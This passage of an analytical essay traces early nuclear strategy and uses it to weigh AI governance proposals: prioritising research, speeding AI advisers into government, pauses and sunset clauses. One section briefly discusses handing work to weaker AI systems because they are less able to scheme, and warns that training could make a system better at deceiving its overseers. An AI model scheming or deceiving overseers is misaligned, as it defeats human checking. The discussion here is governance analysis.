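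- survive the enemy's attack;
- receive a decision to retaliate;
- reach enemy territory with enough fuel;
- get past fighters and missiles;
- destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation.

As an invented example, suppose a country has 100 bombers and each of the five wartime hurdles independently stops 30% of those that reach it. About 17 succeed (100 × 0.7⁵). If a surprise attack instead destroys 95% of the bombers on the ground, only about one succeeds (100 × 0.05 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 1.2). Doubling the fleet to 200 raises that to two or three, whereas protecting the original 100 so that only 30% are lost on the ground raises it to 17.

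Brodie had already called for a protected force in 1946. Wohlstetter showed, with numbers, how hard it would be to build one. He complained that most experts still thought deterrence followed automatically once both sides had nuclear weapons, and named Churchill, Kissinger and Truman's former secretary of state, Acheson, among them.

Some of the understanding also went out of date quickly. In the year RAND published the base study, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defences planned for the bombers would be entirely ineffective against long-range missiles, which the Soviet Union might have by the end of the decade.

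### Schelling on fear, commitment and arms control

One way to protect bombers is to get them into the air before the enemy's weapons arrive. According to *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson 2019), the US Strategic Air Command was putting up to a third of its bombers on fifteen-minute alert by October 1957. But crews who take off at the first warning will sometimes take off for a false alarm. Wohlstetter had proposed that they fly to a set point and continue only if they received another order. When the Air Force briefed the National Security Council on this procedure in April 1958, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether Soviet leaders might mistake such a flight for a real attack and launch their own.

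That spring the economist Thomas Schelling was working on the same danger. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational opponents could drive each other towards a war that neither wanted, because each feared the other's fear. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how. Suppose each side begins a crisis with a 2% chance of attacking, and adds to it half of the other side's chance. Both settle at the value of *p* for which

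*p* = 2% + 0.5*p*,

which is 4%. If each side adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, they settle at 20%. If each adds the whole of it, their fears keep growing and never settle. Protecting the weapons on both sides makes each less afraid of waiting, and so brings the fraction down.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling explained how a negotiator can gain by giving up options. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its threat to stand and fight becomes believable. Few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war deliberately, since the war would destroy the country making the threat. A government could more credibly threaten to take steps that raised the risk of a war nobody intended.

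Schelling and Morton Halperin applied similar reasoning to arms control in 1961. They argued that enemies have a common interest in avoiding accidental war and making surprise attack less tempting. Two countries could therefore cooperate on communications, or on the kinds of weapons they built, without trusting each other or necessarily having fewer weapons.

### What later governments undid

The early decisions had very different histories.

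| Early decision | What happened later |
| --- | --- |
| No sharing of technical information with Britain (1946) | Congress relaxed the ban in 1954, and the two countries signed a broad agreement in 1958 |
| Bombs in civilian custody (1946, confirmed in 1948) | Truman transferred nine bombs to the Air Force in 1951, and by 1967 the armed forces held all finished weapons |
| Only the President decides on use (1948) | Still the rule, although President Eisenhower authorised some commanders in advance to act in an emergency |
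| Reliance on atomic bombing (from about 1948) | The stockpile grew from 299 warheads in 1950 to more than 31,000 in 1967, then fell to about 3,700 by 2023 |
| No international ownership, after the talks failed (1948) | Still none, although an international agency founded in 1957 inspects plants that countries own |

Reversing a decision did not always restore the earlier situation. By 1958 Britain had tested its own atomic and hydrogen bombs. It might have built them even if the sharing had never stopped, but the new agreement came too late to remove one of its reasons for building them.

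A policy's survival also doesn't show that the first decision locked it in. The 1950 stockpile was about 1% the size of the 1967 stockpile, so later governments chose nearly all of the growth, and they could consult Brodie, RAND and eventually Schelling. The Eisenhower administration relied on nuclear weapons because they offered a cheap way to protect allies without fighting another war like Korea or matching Soviet conventional forces, at least while the Soviet arsenal was small and vulnerable (Cato Institute, 2013). The Air Force gained most from this policy, and its annual budget authority rose from $11.5 billion in 1954 to $18.6 billion in 1960. The choices of the 1940s had created factories, military plans and expectations that made this policy easier to pursue, but nobody can say how much of the later growth those choices caused.

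Presidential control may have lasted simply because later governments thought it was right. Brodie's theory might not have supported it. He wanted the commander of the retaliatory force to be independent enough to act once certain that atomic bombs were hitting the country, because the attack might have killed the leaders in Washington. Eisenhower's advance authorisations addressed the same problem.

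### Giving Truman's advisers the ideas of 1961

Even if Truman's advisers had known everything that Wohlstetter and Schelling would write by 1961, it would have helped them little in deciding whether to bomb Hiroshima. The later theory is mainly about enemies who can strike back, but Japan, as Brodie pointed out, could not retaliate in kind and had already lost the war strategically.

The vulnerability of American bombers was not yet a pressing problem either. The Soviet Union had no atomic bomb until August 1949 and needed several more years to build a force that could threaten many bases at once. RAND published its analysis two years before the period it covered, so the analysis came in time, although the Air Force was slow to act on parts of it.

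In 1949, Harmon's committee told war planners that their planned atomic attack would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and they kept relying on the attack anyway. Better theory might have made the planners of 1948 and 1949 ask sooner what atomic bombing would achieve, but they might well have set aside its unwelcome conclusions too.

The available ideas supported both sides of the debate over building the hydrogen bomb. The scientists who thought atomic bombs were enough had a strong case if Brodie was right that extra destructive power adds little once a country can retaliate. Borden's reasoning favoured building the new bomb. Wohlstetter would have asked how many of the existing bombs could survive an attack, and that number can't be worked out from either argument.

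I think the later ideas had the best chance of helping with arms control. Brodie explained in 1946 that a ban on atomic bombs needed almost 100% effective safeguards, because a country that secretly kept a few would have a monopoly. If both sides keep some protected bombs, a few hidden ones change little, so, unlike international ownership, an agreement that allows this can work with imperfect inspection.

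An adviser who thought this way might have taken more interest in Fermi and Rabi's proposal that both countries renounce the hydrogen bomb. Neither country could be sure a design worked without a full test, and fallout had just revealed the Soviet atomic test. A mutual promise not to test would therefore have been fairly easy to check, even without inspectors on Soviet territory.

The Soviet government would still have had to agree. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build an atomic bomb. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Freedman and Michaels (2019), in *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy*, suggest that the victors of 1945 might have managed stricter controls if they had avoided a new conflict, but that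 proposals soon failed because of Cold War suspicions. If suspicion was the main obstacle, a cleverer American plan would probably have failed too. A narrow test ban would have required less of Stalin than opening his country to inspectors, so his likely refusal of inspections doesn't prove he would have refused a test ban.

More theory could also have led to worse advice. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Schelling sent the Kennedy administration a paper on how to use nuclear weapons if it had to. According to Wilson, Schelling recommended a "selective and threatening use" to impress on Soviet leaders the risk of general war and make them back down. Kennedy's national security adviser put the paper in the President's weekend reading. In the Berlin crisis of 1948, Truman had no such theory and supplied the city by air. The situations differed, since the Soviet Union had no bomb in 1948, but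 it is hard to argue that Truman's advisers would have done better with Schelling's paper.

### What the strategists knew

Historians disagree about how much understanding the strategists added. Bruce Kuklick thinks they added little. According to Origins' review of his 2006 book *Blind Oracles*, he concludes that defence intellectuals knew no more than earlier decision-makers had. Eisenhower disliked abstract theory, and the Air Force generally ignored RAND's suggestions unless they helped justify a larger budget. The bomber alert procedure, which the Air Force adopted, was an exception. Presidents paid more attention to intellectuals in the 1960s, but Kuklick does not think policy improved. In his account, Kennedy's advisers misread the Cuban missile crisis as a victory for gradual escalation and then applied the same formula in Vietnam. He would still keep experts in government, because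 the alternative is to leave decisions to habit, authority or chance.

The central doctrine was stability, in which neither side gains by striking first. Wilson and Marc Trachtenberg disagree about where the idea came from. Trachtenberg thinks it developed fairly naturally from earlier worries about vulnerable forces. Wilson argues that Schelling borrowed it from the economic models he had built in the 1940s, and that he knew almost nothing about protecting bombers when he did so. Wohlstetter added the word "stability" to his own draft a few months later, to support policies he had recommended for years.

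If Trachtenberg is right, a government that had funded serious work on vulnerability in 1946 could probably have had the doctrine several years sooner. If Wilson is right, the doctrine depended partly on one man's training, so an earlier effort might have produced a different doctrine. In that case, early funding would still have produced ideas, but nobody could have been confident that they were the right ones.

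The strategists never settled their disagreements. Herman Kahn of RAND held that the best way to deter a war was to be able to fight it, win and recover, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. According to *Preponderance Lost*, Nitze still believed in 1966 that American superiority made the world more stable, which is hard to reconcile with the view that stability requires each side to be able to retaliate. U.S. Naval Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Debate* listed as an open question whether nuclear weapons were different in kind from other weapons or only a more efficient way to package destructive energy. Recent writers are no closer to agreement. War on the Rocks' *Was There a Nuclear Revolution* suggests the weapons were perhaps less revolutionary than Brodie thought, though they made leaders unusually restrained in a crisis. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) calls American nuclear policies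 "often puzzling" and recommends intellectual humility.

Freedman and Michaels describe the debates as partly cyclical and say the main questions have no definitive answers because nobody has fought a nuclear war since 1945. We can show that the officials of 1945 to 1950 made their decisions before others had developed certain ideas, but without evidence from such a war, we cannot judge those decisions as if the later ideas were known to be correct.

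The case shows that a government can make large and partly lasting decisions about a new technology while almost nobody has studied their consequences. It also gives reason to doubt that study alone would have been enough, since Brodie's essay was on sale before most of the decisions and officials had Harmon's report before the last of them. One case cannot show how often early decisions last, or how often better preparation improves them. Historians also study this case because its stakes were so high, and they would have paid far less attention to a technology whose early rules governments quietly corrected.

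## Proposals for deciding well before the advice arrives

Truman could have made a better-informed decision about the hydrogen bomb in 1950 by ordering the strategy review earlier, waiting for its results, or deciding only provisionally. Some proposals for AI are similar. Researchers would focus on the questions that cannot wait, developers and governments would try to get good AI advice into use sooner, and governments would postpone some decisions and make others only provisionally.

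### Working on the questions that cannot wait

*Which questions can't we punt?* starts from the premise that AI strategy has more open questions than researchers have time to answer. The post's early period ends roughly when strategic research capacity has grown a hundredfold, at which point the field could repeat a year of its present work in under four days. The post therefore recommends that researchers leave late-stage questions alone unless they have a particular reason to answer them now.

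Under this rule, researchers would put off designing a legal system shared by people and superintelligent agents, or deciding how to divide the galaxies. They would instead study how to govern the weaker systems that come first, and which of society's checks on power will stop working once AI does much of society's work, because waiting to see which checks fail would be dangerous. They would still estimate when a postponed question is likely to arise and spend a little effort on a first answer, in case they have misjudged what can wait.

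The rule works better for sorting individual questions than whole fields. The post predicts that space governance will come up mostly after the early period, while *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls it unusually pressing because diplomats may soon draft a major treaty. These views can both be right, since nobody needs to decide soon how to divide the galaxies, but rules on asteroid mining could become precedents.

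The philosopher Toby Ord replies that timing should be treated as a discount. If *p* is the chance that AI will do the work on a topic before anyone needs the results, work done today keeps about 1 − *p* of its value. Ord therefore thinks timing should influence the choice of topic but "isn't a filter".

He also considers how a whole field should divide its effort. He assumes logarithmic returns, which means that doubling the work on a topic always adds the same value, however much people have already done. The field then gets the most from its effort if each topic's share is proportional to

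importance × (1 − *p*).

With 100 researchers and three invented topics, the division looks like this:

| Topic | Chance that AI does the work in time | Researchers if all topics matter equally | Researchers if C matters ten times as much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0% | 63 | 40 |
| B | 50% | 31 | 20 |
| C | 90% | 6 | 40 |

Even when topic C is no more important than the others, it gets six researchers, more than a small first attempt would need.

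One of the post's co-authors accepted this mathematics but questioned its inputs. Work on topic B matters only if AI fails to do it in time, the co-author argued, so researchers should estimate what the work would be worth in that case. With a 50% chance that AI will do the work in time, there is no discount if the work would be worth twice the usual estimate, but only a quarter of the value remains if it would be worth half. The co-author was unsure which was more likely. Ord agreed that the method was technically correct but did not know whether it would change the answer much.

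They disagreed more about how high *p* can go. The author thought that probabilities above 90% were often reasonable. By analogy, people before the Industrial Revolution could have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity for thinking about space strategy by the time anyone went to the moon. Ord found it hard to be that confident about most topics, because outside researchers may not have access to the best tools and ideas need time to spread before anyone acts on them. The restricted and unreleased models of 2026 give some support to his worry about access. Confidence above 90% seems reasonable for the division of the galaxies, but not for decisions that companies and governments are already making.

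Research is also better suited to postponement than other kinds of preparation. Even with a good plan, a network for detecting new diseases still needs equipment, and people still have to persuade one another to form a political coalition. But postponing research has drawbacks too. AI systems may learn strategy partly from examples of people doing it well, and if people leave a question entirely to AI, there will be fewer such examples and fewer people who can recognise a good answer.

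### Getting good advice into use sooner

MacAskill and Moorhouse think getting useful AI even a few months earlier could matter enormously during an intelligence explosion. Suppose two countries must agree by January 2030 on how to inspect each other's data centres, and an AI inspector that would not leak their secrets is due that March. If developers finished it four months earlier, in November 2029, the negotiators could write it into the agreement.

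Developers can speed up the development of a particular tool by collecting data for it, writing tests that measure its performance, or building software that helps an existing model do the job. For strategic advice, much of the useful data is in records that show how people reached a conclusion, such as negotiators' notes and early drafts of reports, which are rarely published. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest training a model on texts in date order and having it make forecasts along the way, though they warn that this could prove difficult. For example, a model trained only on texts up to 2015 would predict the events of 2016. Because those events have already happened, it would get feedback on each forecast without a year's wait.

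Public and charitable money probably achieves most where few customers would pay for a tool, as with treaty inspection or research on AI governance.

There is some evidence that such tools can improve people's beliefs. In an experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, brief conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. Follow-up work suggested that people were persuaded mostly by relevant facts. But listeners in other experiments were poor at noticing false claims, so an inaccurate adviser with the same persuasive skill could mislead them.

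Officials also need permission to use the tools. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend that governments revise or waive their procurement rules, negotiate confidentiality agreements that cover future models, and start training staff now. Approval delays matter more as AI improves faster. If a company releases a much better model every three months and an office takes nine months to approve each one, its staff will always be three models behind. An office could avoid much of this delay by approving a secure system and a contract in advance, so that it only has to test each new model.

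Early work can affect what the advice is like as well as when it arrives. An AI system instructed to obey both the American Constitution and the President might receive a presidential order that seems to violate the Constitution. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to decide beforehand how confident the system must be before it refuses. A specification that forbids the system from helping anyone seize power could protect the public even if officials rely heavily on AI, provided outsiders can verify that the system follows it.

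Developers could also put more effort into training AI systems in conceptual reasoning, which they would otherwise neglect because it is hard to grade. This would help with the early handover that Greenblatt recommends, in which people defer to systems only just capable enough for the job. Suppose a careful developer has a three-month lead and needs 25 years' worth of thinking about safety and strategy in that time, a hundred times what people could do. If checking work takes people a tenth as long as doing it, they can check only ten times what they could produce themselves, so they would have to accept most of the work unchecked. With better training in conceptual reasoning, a generally weaker system could do that work, and a weaker system is probably less able to scheme and less likely to try.

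This benefit depends on the developer using the improvement to hand over to a weaker system. If the developer hands over on a fixed date regardless, the training could make the same system better at deceiving its overseers. If the developer never hands over, human checking will still limit how much useful work gets done.

### Moving the deadline

Pausing AI development to gain time can delay the AI adviser along with the decision. In a hypothetical case, an adviser becomes competent after another 1.5 years of AI progress, and a decision falls due after two years of progress. Officials need one calendar year for testing and procurement, which they can do during a pause.

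| | Adviser becomes competent | Officials start using it | Decision falls due |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No pause | 1.5 years from now | 2.5 years | 2 years |
| One-year pause, starting now | 2.5 years | 3.5 years | 3 years |
| One-year pause, starting when the adviser is competent | 1.5 years | 2.5 years | 3 years |

With the early pause, officials still get the advice half a year after the decision, as they would without a pause, while the later pause gets it to them half a year before. An early pause can still help if people use it to prepare. If they cut testing and procurement from a year to four months, officials could start using the adviser two months before the decision. The pauses of 2026 lasted only days or weeks, long enough to repair a security flaw but too short to vet an adviser on treaties.

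A government that wants to pause at the right moment needs a way to recognise that moment. Each advance may seem modest, so people could keep putting off the decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger that marks the start of the intelligence explosion, such as AI doing 50% of the work of machine-learning researchers. The agreement need not slow anyone down until the trigger is reached, but everyone must accept how it is measured. A rival government could reasonably dispute a figure like Anthropic's 26%, which is based on a Claude model's ratings.

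AI researchers could also enforce limits for a while. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a "union of concerned computer scientists" whose members refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. The researchers would have to organise before AI can do their jobs, because a strike would have little effect after that.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a way to slow the fastest period of change by starting the intelligence explosion earlier. Suppose software efficiency can double only ten more times before it reaches a limit. If all ten doublings happen after AI takes over AI research, the same chips become about 1,000 times as productive during the explosion. If developers achieve four of the doublings beforehand, only a 64-fold gain remains. The fastest change would then be less extreme, and people might have good AI advice for longer before the hardest decisions. But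 faster progress now would also bring forward decisions about access and compute, for which people already lack good advice. The argument also depends on a limit to software efficiency that nobody has measured.

A moratorium on one irreversible act would require much less of governments than a general pause. Interstellar settlement is a good candidate. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the minimum energy needed to accelerate ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light is less than the Sun emits in a minute. Nobody could catch the probes after launch, because later ones could hardly go any faster. No company is close to making money from such launches, so a clause requiring broad international consent for them might meet little opposition today.

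In *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), the philosopher Caleb argues for a stricter condition, that people should not begin effectively irreversible space colonisation unless they have demonstrated robust constraints that limit suffering. He counts sending microbes to seed life around other stars, and founding colonies that could expand independently, as colonisation of this kind. His condition protects against a launch that everyone has foolishly approved, but somebody would have to judge whether the constraints were robust, and opponents of settlement could dispute that forever.

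Some philosophers would extend the delay to humanity's largest choices in general. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes Ord's description of a "Long Reflection", in which humanity first makes itself safe from permanent ruin and then takes its time deciding what kind of future it wants. Humanity would still have to make early decisions about AI, because it could begin such a reflection only if nobody had already seized the power to choose for everyone.

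### Deciding provisionally

When a decision cannot wait, legislators can add a sunset clause to the law, which ends it on a set date unless they renew it, or a review clause, which only requires someone to evaluate it. Either would let them act on their current judgement while ensuring that someone reconsiders the question when better advice may be available.

Evidence on whether sunset clauses end laws is mixed. *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) reports that temporary laws in Israel rose from 3.49% of legislation in the first parliament to 15.41% in the nineteenth. Most of the temporary laws studied expired, but the findings cast doubt on the idea that legislators use such laws as experiments. In the United States, a movement in the late 1970s promoted sunset laws to limit the size of government. Legislators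 "rubber-stamped" most of them for extension, according to *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*.

Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues (2005) offer an explanation in *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses*, based on earlier research and a survey of nine countries and the European Union. An expiry date is meant to make a rule's supporters prove that it is still needed, but in practice it gives them advance notice to mobilise. The agencies and interest groups that wanted the rule have expertise and allies, while the officials responsible for cutting regulation usually have no comparable coalition. If a licensing rule for AI developers expired in 2029, the licensed companies might lobby to keep it, but companies that the rule had prevented from forming could not lobby against it.

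People may also judge an existing rule more leniently than a new one. Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, asked Jewish Israelis whether security services should be allowed to use physical means when interrogating terrorism suspects. In the first of three experiments, 1,206 people each read one of 20 versions of the policy, which varied in how long it would last and how long it had already been in force. Across the experiments, people were more willing to approve a temporary policy when it was presented as a compromise. They were also more willing to extend an existing policy than to approve a new one, even though the researchers had not told them whether the existing policy worked. The result suggests how an expiry date could help a restriction win approval and then become permanent, though the participants were members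 of the public and legislators might behave differently.

Sunset reviews have worked better where somebody has the job of carrying them out. The Knee Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) reports that the Texas Sunset Commission's latest round produced 100 statutory reforms and an estimated $135 million in net savings over five years. The commission has saved an estimated $1.1 billion since 1985, or $17 for every dollar spent on it. These savings don't show whether government decisions became wiser, which is harder to measure.

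Australia uses expiry dates much more widely. Its regulations and similar legal instruments lapse after ten years unless they are exempt or officials defer the date, and a review found the system effective overall, according to *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022). Texas reviews its agencies every 12 years. Both periods are at least twice the five years that *Which questions can't we punt?* guesses for the whole early period, so an AI rule on either schedule might not be reviewed until years after better advice had arrived.

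Molloy and colleagues conclude that sunset clauses protect democracy only with careful drafting and a substantive review. Among other measures, they recommend an independent reviewer who reports to the legislature. Without a serious review, an expiry date can do harm, because legislators may pass a bad law assuming that someone will examine it properly later.

It also matters who can renew a rule, because a temporary power is harder to make permanent when whoever benefits from it cannot renew it alone. According to the Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States*, expiry dates give American state legislatures a bargaining tool against the executive, because an agency can lose its authority if legislators do nothing. The same arrangement could limit a president's power over AI. Trump can extend the Super Intelligence Force's 120-day period himself, but if its authority came from a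 law that expired after a year, he would need Congress to renew it.

However, frequent expiry dates can also cause good rules to lapse. If a safety rule needs renewal every year and has an 80% chance each time, its chance of surviving five renewals is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A legislature could instead keep the rule in force until it votes on the reviewer's report, and set a deadline for the vote. That would protect a safety rule from a delay in Congress. Automatic expiry is safer for a power that officials might abuse.

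### Where the proposals conflict

Tools that improve advice for a careful government also improve it for everyone else. A planning system that helps officials prepare to resist a coup could help someone carry one out, and a negotiation tool could help a small group conspire. Some of these tools could also make provisional agreements permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI "treaty bots" that enforce an agreement between two countries, possibly long after both have come to regret it. An expiry date in the treaty would prevent this only if the countries built it into the enforcement system from the start.

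A pause is harder to maintain when several companies each decide whether to keep to it. If six companies agree to pause and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all six do is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. A single national project would need only one decision to stop. But as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, merging AI development into one project could increase the risk that a few people take control. Outside inspectors could make it safer to leave the companies separate by giving each one evidence that the others have stopped.

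Before a pause starts, governments also have to decide which work must stop, who checks, and what would justify starting again, all without the advice they are pausing to wait for. A poor choice could give one agency lasting control over AI development, or let the company that wants to resume judge whether resuming is safe. Governments could set an expiry date for the pause, but a developer might then wait for that date without fixing anything. If they require proof of safety instead, they need a test that people trust, and they may not have one for hard-to-check questions when the pause begins.
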